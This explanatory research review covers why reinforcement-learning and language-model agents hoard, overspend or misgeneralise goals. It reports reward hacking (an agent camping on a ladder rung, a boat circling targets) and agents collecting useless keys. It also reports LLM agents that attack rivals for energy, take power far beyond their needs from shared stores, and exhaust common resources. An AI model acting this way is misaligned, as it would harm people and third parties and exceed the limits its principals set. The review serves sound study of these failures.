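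Kaplowitz first trains a neural network to reproduce the value of savings under the best policy, then gives every household a copy. The households have saved different amounts, but all start with the same, nearly correct estimate of what savings are worth. Each household then updates its copy from its own experience. It always chooses the action it currently estimates to be best, and never tries actions at random.

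These experiences soon diverge. With a 6% risk of losing a job each quarter, about 60% of the households that start with one will keep it for at least eight quarters. Others will have been unemployed for much of that time.

When a household loses its job, it ends up worse off than the network estimated, so the algorithm lowers the estimated value of having the amount the household had saved. A neural network can't easily change its estimate for one amount alone, so the estimates for other amounts fall too, but by less the further they are from that amount. Larger savings now look better by comparison, and the household saves more even though its risk of unemployment hasn't changed.

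With a logarithmic reward, the household chooses its consumption c so that

1/c = γ × estimated value of one more unit saved

If the estimate on the right rises by 30%, consumption falls by as much as 23%. The update also makes the value curve bend more sharply, so the estimated benefit of saving another unit falls faster as savings grow. If the household then receives extra money, it saves a little, soon reaches the point where saving more seems hardly worthwhile, and spends the rest. Past unemployment can therefore make a household spend less in general but spend a larger share of any windfall.

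Kaplowitz tested this by dividing 50 simulated households into two groups, with starting savings below and above the median. Eight quarters later, the simulation calculated how much the unemployed households in each group would spend of an extra payment worth 78% of a quarter's wage. Kaplowitz compared the results with estimates by Ganong and colleagues for unemployed American households that received extra benefits in 2020.

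| Share of extra income spent | Lower initial savings | Higher initial savings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplowitz's simulated households | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Observed households | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The learners reproduce about two-thirds of the observed gap. According to earlier research that Kaplowitz cites, standard models with fully informed households predict that those free of borrowing limits will spend only 3% to 16% of a windfall in a quarter. But the simulation is small, and its periods are quarters, while the observed figures cover spending within about a month of the payment.

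More experience first widens the gap and then removes it. When Kaplowitz let households learn for five quarters before dividing them by savings, the gap was 0.26. After 15 quarters it was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The households may still not have learned the best policy, since after 40 quarters both groups were spending more than half of the extra payment. Kaplowitz also followed a single simulated household for 240 quarters, or 60 years. Its policy first drifted away from the best one and later mostly returned to it.

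Whether such a household hoards depends on its history. Kaplowitz started two households with the same savings, then gave one four quarters of unemployment and the other four quarters of work. The unemployed household learned to consume too little when its savings were low, which is hoarding, while the employed household learned to consume too much at every level of savings. Over the whole simulation, households consumed more than was optimal, so under-saving was the more common error.

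The lasting effect of unemployment was also small. If two households had the same current savings and income, but one had always been unemployed and the other never had, the first would consume about 4% of a quarter's wage less. The effect in data on real households is several times larger, but those data cover two-year periods, so the two aren't directly comparable.

A household might also save too much because it overestimates the risk of unemployment. Kaplowitz calculated the best policy for a household that overestimates this risk by about half. Like a learner with a bad history, this household consumes less, but it spends a smaller share of a windfall, whereas the learner spends a larger one. Giving an agent a windfall could help show which error is causing it to save too much.

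### Why a learner may save too little

Saving helps an agent only if it later spends what it saved, and an untrained agent rarely does both in the right order. In the earlier ten-step run with 5% growth and proportional reward, an agent with γ = 0.99 should spend nothing until the last step. If it starts training by choosing at random, at each step, between keeping everything and spending everything, it reaches the tenth step with its stock intact in only one run in 512. In half the runs it spends everything at the first step, so it quickly gathers evidence about immediate spending but almost none about the best policy.

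Exploration can also make saving less valuable while the agent is learning. Suppose random actions have a 5% chance of destroying the stock at each step. As long as the agent keeps exploring, it does best to spend everything at once, just as it did with the 5% risk of cancellation in the earlier example.

Some learning methods include this risk in their value estimates. Expected SARSA, for example, averages over the actions the agent might take next, including random ones. If a designer trains an agent this way and then turns off exploration, the agent may keep spending too early because it learned to protect itself from its own mistakes. Q-learning, which Kaplowitz's model uses, leaves this risk out because it assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest estimated value.

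### Why a learner may save too much

Rare disasters are hard to learn about from experience. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening at each step, 37% of agents will see none in 100 steps, and 26% will see at least two. Agents that see none have no evidence that they need a reserve. Those that see two or more have experienced disasters at no less than twice the true rate, and may keep too large a reserve. Agents with the same algorithm, objective and environment may therefore learn to save different amounts.

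The agent may also have too little experience of spending. If the critic initially underestimates the value of spending a lot, the actor will avoid it, and the agent won't collect the experience that would correct the estimate. The same can happen with saving, which may be why Shi's low-exploration agent consumed nearly everything. Noise helps with both problems, but Shi's high-exploration agent shows that adding more isn't a reliable solution.

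All these agents misjudge how useful a stock will be for getting reward. This differs from valuing the stock for its own sake, which could lead an agent to collect useless things.

### Training with a shorter horizon than the task

Even an agent that has learned its training objective perfectly may spend too early if the designer set γ too low for the task. One reason to set γ low is to make it easier to credit rewards to actions. Fedus and colleagues point out that γ also helps keep training stable and that researchers often tune it like any other setting of the algorithm.

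A high γ can make training unstable because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. If each update adds an error of e to the target, and the critic passes the error back through all the earlier steps, the total error can reach

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

This is 10 times the original error when γ = 0.9 and 100 times when γ = 0.99. Rawat notes that some of Atashbar and Shi's training runs failed to converge when γ was high and the critic's settings were poor.

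The effect of a lower γ on saving depends on the returns. In Shi's economy, training with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 would reduce the best share to invest from 39.6% to 36%, and long-run capital by about 15%. The effect is much greater for the stock with a constant 5% return per step. With a logarithmic reward, the same change would make that stock shrink instead of grow.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* includes a controlled test of the discount factor γ. Agents learned in grid worlds with ten values of γ, from 0.5 to 1. The researchers scored them mainly on total undiscounted reward.

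| Task | Maximum length in steps | Best effective horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 40 equal rewards | 5,000 | 16 to 32 |
| Reach a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava | 2,500 | 32 to 512 |
| Reach a 36-point jackpot before it disappears, and collect eight small rewards | 6,250 | 128 |

A γ of 1 matched the scoring exactly, but it wasn't the best setting in any of the tasks. The best horizon was always much shorter than the maximum run length. It was about 16 steps when the 40 rewards formed tight clusters and about 32 when they were more spread out. Agents also did better with longer horizons when there were fewer rewards to find.

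These agents collected rewards but had no stock to invest. If they had one, their horizon settings could matter a great deal. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps correspond to γ of about 0.938 and 0.969, on either side of the 0.952 threshold for saving in the example with 5% growth and proportional reward. In that example, an agent with the 16-step horizon would spend everything immediately, while one with the 32-step horizon would keep everything. A designer who chose whichever horizon worked better for collecting rewards would also, without intending to, decide whether the agent saved.

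The paper's solution is an agent that learns a separate value estimate for each of the ten values of γ and learns how much weight to give each one in each situation. This agent earned between 36 and 40 of the 40 available points as the task changed. It always learned to reach the jackpot in the third task but collected the small rewards less reliably. In about half the runs, it gave most weight to values of γ that worked poorly alone.

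### Learning to spend before the end

There is little evidence on whether trained agents learn to build up a stock and then spend it down before a run ends. Shi's and Kaplowitz's models have no last step. Rawat's runs stop after 200 steps, but the agents observe only their capital and productivity, so they cannot detect when the end is near.

The clearest example comes from *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a large population of households over 128 steps. Each household observes its own wealth and income, the wage and the interest rate, but not the step number, and chooses what share of its wealth to consume. Wages and interest rates depend on the population's total wealth.

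The researchers trained one policy with a memory of past wages and interest rates and another without. Only households with a memory learned to spend their wealth near the end, which pushed wages down and interest rates up. A household without a memory has to make the same choice at step 20 and step 120 if its wealth, income and the prices are the same, but one with a memory can use the history of prices to tell roughly how much time has passed.

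The two policies did about equally well on the study's main measure, which is how much a single household could gain by switching to the best response to everyone else. As in Shi's economy, an obvious difference in the stock may barely affect the score.

The training method also used the exact rules for how a household's wealth and income change, which most agents don't have, and learned only from samples of the shocks that affect everyone. The experiment shows that an agent needs some way to track time before it can spend down its stock on schedule. An agent that finishes with a large stock may therefore have learned the best policy available to it without a way to track time. Wibault and colleagues didn't vary the length of the run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the households would start spending earlier or later if the deadline moved.

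## Why would an agent collect things it has no use for?

An agent may hoard a resource because it has come to value having it, even if it correctly judges how useful its savings will be. Designers can cause this by rewarding the agent for having the resource as well as for using it. It can also happen by accident if collecting the resource always coincides with getting the reward during training.

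### A small bonus for holding

Suppose an agent has one unit of a resource, and using it brings a reward of 1, once. The designer wants the agent to keep supplies on hand, so adds a bonus of b for every step at which the agent holds the unit. An agent that never uses it collects

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

Holding the unit forever is better than using it now if the discounted bonuses add up to more than 1. With γ = 0.99, a bonus slightly above 0.01 per step is enough. The threshold is 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and 0.001 when γ = 0.999, so a smaller bonus can mislead a more patient agent.

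If the bonus is above the threshold, each extra step of holding the unit increases the total, so without a deadline the agent never stops holding it. This is the best policy for the reward function as written, but it is hoarding if the designer wanted the agent to hold the unit for a while and then use it.

For most of a run, this agent looks like one that is building up a stock to spend later. The difference shows when the resource becomes useless. An agent that was saving only to spend then has no reason to collect more, but an agent with a bonus of 0.011 and γ = 0.99 keeps collecting and would give up as much as 1.1 units of other reward for one more useless unit.

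An agent's behavior at a deadline is a less reliable sign. At the last step, using the unit brings 1 and holding it brings only 0.011, so an agent that knows the deadline uses the unit then, just as an investor would. A test that checked only whether agents draw down their resources at the end of a run would miss this agent, though it would catch one that gets no reward from using the resource.

| What the agent gets reward for | At a known last step | When the resource becomes useless |
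|---|---|---|
| Using units | Uses what it has left | Stops collecting |
| Using units, plus a small bonus for holding them | Uses what it has left | Keeps collecting |
| Holding units only | Keeps everything | Keeps collecting |

### When a means pays a little too much

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a similar problem in which the agent can reach its terminal goal repeatedly. Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it moves to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

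A farmer who waits for a harvest, takes a penalty of 1 to store the corn and then holds a feast would be in the same position. Suppose the feast is worth 100 and ε is 0.01, so the wait for a harvest averages 100 steps. A full cycle then averages 102 steps and brings a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 a step, which is the best the farmer can do. The worst policy is to fill the storehouse and stay there, for a reward of −1 at every step.

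Now suppose the designer's reward function is correct except that it pays M/20, or 5, for being at the storehouse:

1. An agent that stays at the storehouse earns 5 a step.
2. An agent that completes the cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step.
3. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a step.

A smaller error would have the same effect. An extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), gives the exact condition. With a reward of 0 in the common state, the agent stays at the instrumental goal (the storehouse) if its reward is above εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 in this example. Changing the storehouse's reward from −1 to 1 is therefore enough to make the worst policy look best, although the change is only 2% of the feast's reward.

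Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward and value:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The storehouse has a high value because the feast is one step away. In this example, its value is about 97 higher than the common state's, and the agent stays there if β is above about 2%. The paper proves that, however small the minimum level of mixing, the agent chooses the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

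### Which environments are sensitive

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in any environment where the agent can't often visit the states with high reward but can often visit others that have high value and much lower reward than average.

If harvests came more quickly, the same mistake would do no harm. With ε = 0.5, the wait averages two steps and the whole cycle takes four. Under the mistaken reward function, completing the cycle earns the agent about 26 a step, which is more than the 5 for staying at the storehouse, so it doesn't stay.

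An agent can use each unit of a consumable resource only once, but it can often hold that unit for many steps. A bonus for holding such resources is therefore most dangerous when they are slow to replace.

Marklund and colleagues find the pattern in earlier experiments with Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key that would complete the level. Its reward function, which another algorithm had learned from human feedback, also rewarded it for being near the top. The agent could complete the level only once but could stay on the ladder indefinitely, so it stayed on the top rung. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. Another agent, learning to ride a bicycle, was rewarded for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it without arriving.

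Each of these agents kept earning reward for an intermediate step and never reached the goal that step was meant to serve, though none of them was storing a resource.

### How means get into the reward

Designers often deliberately reward the means to a goal, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may rarely get there by chance. Rewarding progress, known as reward shaping, gives the agent something to learn from earlier.

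A reward function learned from people's choices can also reward things that are only means to an end. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or just want to be healthy. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the algorithm treats their choices as judgments of only the rewards within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, so they may prefer a clip that ends with a full storehouse to one that ends with an empty one, even if nobody eats in either. The algorithm may then learn to reward the full storehouse itself.

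Marklund and colleagues prove that this can make the algorithm learn the value of each state instead of its reward, apart from a constant. The proof assumes that people who judge the future correctly make a very large number of comparisons between single steps from the same state. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

Shaping doesn't have to change which policy is best. Marklund and colleagues point to a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, which in effect later deducts the bonuses it gives the agent. If the designer assigns a potential of b to holding a unit, the agent receives γb when it acquires the unit, loses (1 − γ)b for each step it holds it, and loses b when it uses it. Once the agent has the unit, it loses a discounted total of b whether it holds the unit forever or uses it at once, so the shaping favours neither. In a run with a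 last step, the bonus on any leftover units must also be deducted. But this method is for bonuses that a designer adds deliberately, and a reward function learned from people's choices doesn't come with labels showing which rewards are for means and which are for ends.

### Keys and chests

An agent trained with a correct reward function may still learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by reaching it and opened a chest by reaching it with a key, which used up the key. Only opening chests brought a reward.

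The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated mazes, with γ = 0.999. These mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. One corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys it already held, and sometimes the agent spent the rest of the run trying to collect those. The behaviour was consistent across several training runs. The paper describes it and shows that the average reward was much lower than in training, but it doesn't count the surplus keys.

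Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. Keys were an easier target to learn from because the agent encountered them more often than it received rewards. Training also penalized delay only slightly, since at γ = 0.999 a 50-step detour reduces the value of a later reward by about 5%.

The agent may still have valued keys only as a means to a reward. It had never seen more keys than chests, so it could have learned that every key leads to a reward and applied that lesson where it was no longer true. It also tried to collect keys it already had, which is harder to explain this way and suggests that it was responding to the sight of a key.

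Another of the paper's experiments shows why it can be misleading to attribute a single goal to such an agent: the part that chooses its actions (the actor) and the part that estimates their value (the critic) can learn different things. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to being beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had been in training. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor moved through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate fell.

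### Training with surplus keys

If an agent learns to collect useless keys because its training mazes never have more keys than chests, a designer can add some mazes that do. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how many are needed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent put too much effort into collecting keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys.

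An agent can collect things it has no use for because training rarely finds the exact best policy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and training stops when the agent's average reward is within 0.05 of the best possible. If only 4% of the mazes have surplus keys, an agent could score 0 in all of them and still meet that standard.

The researchers also tried choosing mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets. An agent that wastes time collecting surplus keys has high regret in mazes that contain them, so the algorithm gives it more of those mazes. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, the most flexible version of their algorithm worked even when only one maze in 100,000 in the original mix had surplus keys.

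Designers usually can't calculate the best possible reward, so the researchers also estimated it from the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in each maze. With this estimate, the same version did worse than standard training. An agent that rarely opens the few available chests never finds out how much reward it is missing, so its estimated regret is too low. The estimate therefore tends to fail in the mazes where the agent most needs correction.

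Later training may not remove a goal that an agent learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. When they later let the agents choose between pairs of objects, the agents still tended to favour the first object's features, even if the second object had shared neither. If the second object had shared one feature with the first, the agents favoured that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one.

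These agents didn't store anything, but the result suggests a risk that an agent trained first to gather a resource and only later to use it will keep some of its attraction to gathering.

### Would a language model collect useless keys?

Thorstad doubts that we can infer much about more capable systems from this experiment. A simple agent that has only played one game may come to value keys for themselves, but Thorstad argues that a language model is less likely to make such errors because it learns from text on almost every subject. When Thorstad suggested collecting keys without opening chests, GPT-4o rejected the idea because the game gives points only for opened chests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin-collecting agent to illustrate learning the wrong goal, which fits Thorstad's complaint that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

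In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, in text-based mazes. The prompt told it to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

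In other mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, while an agent with no preference would do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in identical mazes without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

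This is evidence against the idea that broad training removes the error, but the effect was much weaker than in Langosco and colleagues' agent. In the mazes without a door, the model reached the goal in 99% of runs and usually left the key alone. The prompt may also have encouraged the model to collect the key, since it explained at length how keys and doors work even when there was no door. The model ran on a low reasoning setting, so a larger model, or the same one with more time to reason, might do better.

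Thorstad's argument is strongest for agents that collect things because they misunderstood the task. It is weaker for agents that collect because they were rewarded for it in training, since understanding that a resource is useless doesn't remove the reward for holding it. A language model trained with such a reward could still collect surplus keys even if it could explain, as GPT-4o did, why they are worthless.

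## What do language-model agents do when a resource keeps them running?

An agent that picks up a useless key wastes only a few moves. Several research groups have put language models in simulated worlds where resources matter more, because each agent has a stock of energy or food and stops running when the stock reaches zero. Such an agent has a reason to keep a reserve, like the agent that might have to pay a 5-unit bill. Whether its reserve is too large depends on its objective, and the researchers' instructions ranged from no goal to surviving for exactly 13 turns.

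### Energy without a stated goal

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami place agents on a 30-by-30 grid that contains sources of energy. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put, and 150 to reproduce, and it gains 50 when it reaches a source. It can also give energy to a nearby agent, or kill one and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules and a warning that an agent will "die" if its energy runs out, but no goal. Without a goal, there is no best policy to compare the agents with, and no amount of energy that is clearly too much.

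When energy was plentiful, some agents gathered far more than they used. In runs with a single agent that couldn't reproduce, GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. The prompt didn't include the length of the run, so a large reserve might still have been useful later.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini agents reproduce. Most did so soon after reaching the required 150 units, but a substantial minority built up much larger stocks first. Some reserve makes sense, since an agent that reproduces with exactly 150 units has nothing left for its next move. But in one sample response printed in the paper, an agent had 343 units, enough to reproduce twice, and several energy sources two moves away. It said it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation", but it stayed where it was and neither reproduced nor collected more energy.

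In a population capped at 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

To test scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, or roughly twice as long if it killed the other one at the start. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83% of trials. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model.

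### When thinking uses up the stock

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) deduct energy from an agent for every token (a short piece of text) it generates, including its reasoning. Larger models lose more. A model with 4 billion parameters loses 30 units per thousand tokens, and one with 9 billion loses 45. Agents gain 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions correctly. They can also donate energy, which is the only way to restart an agent that has run out. Each run had five agents, all small open models, and lasted up to 30 rounds. The researchers ran each condition five times.

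The prompts presented staying active as the agents' main motivation and added a goal. In the individual condition, the wording was "Your goal is to maximize your own energy", and in the collective condition, the goal was to maximise the total energy of all the agents. Both goals call for accumulating energy, so a growing stock doesn't count as hoarding here. A better test of the agents' choices is the energy they earned per unit spent.

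| Model | Rounds active, individual goal | Earned per unit spent | Rounds active, collective goal | Earned per unit spent | Share of actions that were donations, collective goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 1.39 | 23.8 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 1.42 | 28.8 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 0.55 | 19.2 | 0.45 | 13% |
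| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 0.38 | 10.4 | 0.36 | 0% |

With the individual goal, Qwen3.5-9B did the opposite of hoarding. It spent too much energy on reasoning and earned back less than half of it. It still attempted a question in 86% of its decisions, and ran out of energy after about five rounds. Staying idle would have slowed its losses but not stopped them, because agents also used energy for the tokens they spent discussing and choosing their actions.

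Agents with the collective goal donated energy mainly to restart the two largest models, which received 59 donations over the five runs and stayed active longer as a result. But Qwen3.5-9B earned back only 0.36 units for each one it spent, so most of the energy given to it was lost to the group. Agents trying to maximise the total should usually have kept that energy. Gemma4-E4B donated the most and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs.

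Hansen and colleagues also tried deducting the same amount of energy per token from every model. No agent ran out of energy, and none donated any under either goal. In another variant, they halved the number of questions available. The three smaller models still stayed active throughout under the individual goal, and agents spent slightly less energy per round on average.

### Taking more than survival requires

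Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, give agents a goal that makes hoarding easier to identify. They prompt four copies of a model, each with the primary goal "to survive by maintaining your personal power in 13 rounds". An agent loses 1 unit of power per turn and, by the paper's calculation, needs 12.5 units in all. It can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery. It can also take 10 units at a time from a power grid that supplies hospitals and homes, although the prompt forbids this because it harms people.

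Agents start with 10, 15 or 30 units, and the battery contains the same amount. Those that start with 15 or 30 already have enough to survive. No agent can take another's power, so they don't need a larger reserve for protection either.

The researchers ran 11 models ten times at each starting level. They report the power each group took as a multiple of what four agents need. The table shows these figures converted to units per agent for seven of the models.

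| Model | Taken when starting with 30 (0 needed) | Taken when starting with 15 (0 needed) | Taken when starting with 10 (2.5 needed) | Survival when starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 74 | 81 | 88 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 90 | 93 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57 | 73 | 81 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 53 | 62 | 55 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 19 | 24 | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 6 | 3 | 45% |
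| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 40% |

An agent that starts with 30 units could survive by waiting for 13 turns. The o4-mini agents took an average of 74 more units, and must have finished with roughly 90 that they could never use. This is hoarding in the strict sense, unless "maintaining" power means keeping it as high as possible. Even the more restrained models took power they didn't need. The figures imply that ten of the 11 models emptied the shared battery when agents started with 30 units.

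The agents' written reasoning suggests that some of them misjudged how much power they needed. With nine turns left, one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent described its 16 units as "dangerously low". The fixed part of the prompt doesn't include how much power a turn uses, though an agent could see its level falling.

When agents started with 10 units, the battery held exactly enough for each to take the 2.5 more it needed. The Claude 3.5 Haiku agents together drew about that total and almost never touched the grid, yet only 45% survived, probably because some drew more than their share. Two agents drawing the maximum of 5 each would leave nothing for the other two. An agent with a surplus could have transferred some, but eight of the 11 models never did in this condition.

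*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) also mentions resource hoarding among the behaviours of agents in a survival game. It reports the number of trades, attacks and survivors, but not how much food the agents held.

### Why rivals make waiting less worthwhile

An agent that leaves power in a shared battery may find it gone on the next turn. The same problem arises when the shared resource can regrow. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that includes a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good.

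Suppose an agent has the lake to itself, two months remain, and reward is proportional to the catch. With 100 tons in the lake, it should catch 50, because the other 50 will double to 100 for the last month. Catching one more ton now would leave two fewer tons to catch next month.

Now suppose two agents share the lake. Each catches 25 tons this month, and they will divide whatever is there next month equally. If one of them catches an extra ton, the lake will have two tons less next month, but that agent's share will fall by only one. It gains 1 now and loses γ later, so it should take the extra ton if it discounts the future at all. With n agents, a ton left in the lake is worth

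γ × 2/n

to the agent that leaves it. For five agents this is at most 0.4. The earlier condition for waiting, γ × A greater than 1, has become γ × A/n greater than 1.

Diminishing returns soften the effect but don't remove it. Suppose two agents share a stock k that grows by 5% a step, have logarithmic rewards and no deadline, and each spends a constant share of the stock. The value of the stock to each agent is then ln k/(1 − γ) plus a constant. If each spends x, the amount left is k − 2x, and neither can do better by changing its own spending when

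1/x = γ/(1 − γ) × 1/(k − 2x), and therefore x = (1 − γ)k/(2 − γ)

With γ = 0.96, each of the two agents spends 3.8% of the stock a step, and the stock shrinks by 3.1% a step. An equally patient agent that had the stock to itself would spend 4%, and the stock would grow by 0.8% a step, so the decline comes from adding a rival.

Rivals can avoid exhausting a shared resource if they give the future enough weight, according to game-theory results cited in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In the lake, five agents can each catch 10 tons a month for ever, which is worth 10/(1 − γ) to each of them. An agent that takes everything the others leave gets 60 tons once and nothing afterwards. If any excess would end the others' restraint, holding back is better when γ is above about 0.83, an effective horizon of six months. But if all the agents know which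 month is the last, none has a reason to hold back in that month, which weakens the case for restraint in the months before it.

### Lakes, batteries and token budgets

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in the lake and in two equivalent stories, about a pasture and a polluted river. In each run, five copies of a model shared the resource for up to 12 months and could talk to each other after each harvest. Each model played each story five times. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, while most models never did. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, so each agent averaged 20 units instead of the 120 it could have had by taking 10 a month.

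There is evidence that overuse like this may come from a failure to work out the consequences rather than from greed. Groups lasted longer when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone took the same amount. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this hint gives the exact catch above which the resource will shrink. The hint would not have helped an agent that already understood the effects and didn't care about the future. But it may also have worked by suggesting what the researchers wanted.

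These models are now old, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested newer ones. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared a renewable energy reserve. The researchers told each agent to maintain its own electricity supply, and the agents couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew fast enough to meet demand, but otherwise drew it down, which left them less energy later. In the harshest condition, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

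The agents could have avoided this by reducing their demand or storing more energy of their own. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that with γ = 0.95, even agents that cared only about their own supply would have sustained the reserve. The groups behaved more like less patient agents. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents requested what they needed each night without weighing the future. In the harshest condition, demand was 1.2 times the most the reserve could renew in a round, and the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times that amount.

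Rules could solve the problem, but agents have to accept them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of the lake needed fish to survive and could write enforceable rules as short computer programs. They wrote rules that would have saved the group, but voted them down. Giving the group a stock of resources at the start helped somewhat, as did letting the models reason for longer.

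A group can also waste a shared budget without anyone trying to take too much. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), 4 to 16 agents shared a token budget overnight, each managing a different researcher's jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. All the jobs started automatically, so the budget was used up even if the agents did nothing, and much of it could go to jobs that would never finish.

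Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent that managed everyone's jobs. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Without messages, Opus 5 teams achieved only 7% and Sonnet 5 teams 2%. Low scores were especially associated with tokens spent on unfinished jobs. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. An exhausted budget therefore doesn't by itself show that the agents competed greedily for it.

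Paliskara and colleagues also added a team leader, which improved the results at every team size. In one variant, they told the leader that "Unspent budget scores zero" and that any reserve must have a specific purpose and a release time, and they told the other agents to follow the leader's plan. These instructions changed the average score by less than one percentage point, so excessive reserves were probably not what limited these teams' scores.

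Agents can even leave a shared resource unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents a choice of two servers, one able to complete six jobs a round and the other two. When nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents received the same information that the larger server was working again after a failure, all nine chose it. Three failed, and the smaller server stood idle. With the other eight at the larger server, an agent had a two-in-three chance of success there but was certain to succeed at the smaller one.

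Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction about how to use it, led GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents to spread out and complete more jobs. Server capacity can't be saved from one round to the next, so the capacity agents left unused wasn't a reserve. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) similarly finds that more sophisticated agents can make a group do better or worse, depending on the capacity available per agent.

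### Do the agents act out survival stories?

Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about people fighting over the last of the food. A model in a survival simulation may be continuing such a story instead of working out how much energy it needs. Masumori and Ikegami even prompted their agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings". Before attacking, one agent messaged its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

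Masumori and Ikegami tested the effect of the setting by adding one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's original behaviour may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the added sentence didn't change the rules or the amount of energy, so an agent that attacked because it had calculated the value of more energy would have had the same reason to attack in both versions. The result fits the story explanation better, although the evidence is weak. If there were six trials of each version, chance would produce a difference as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time.

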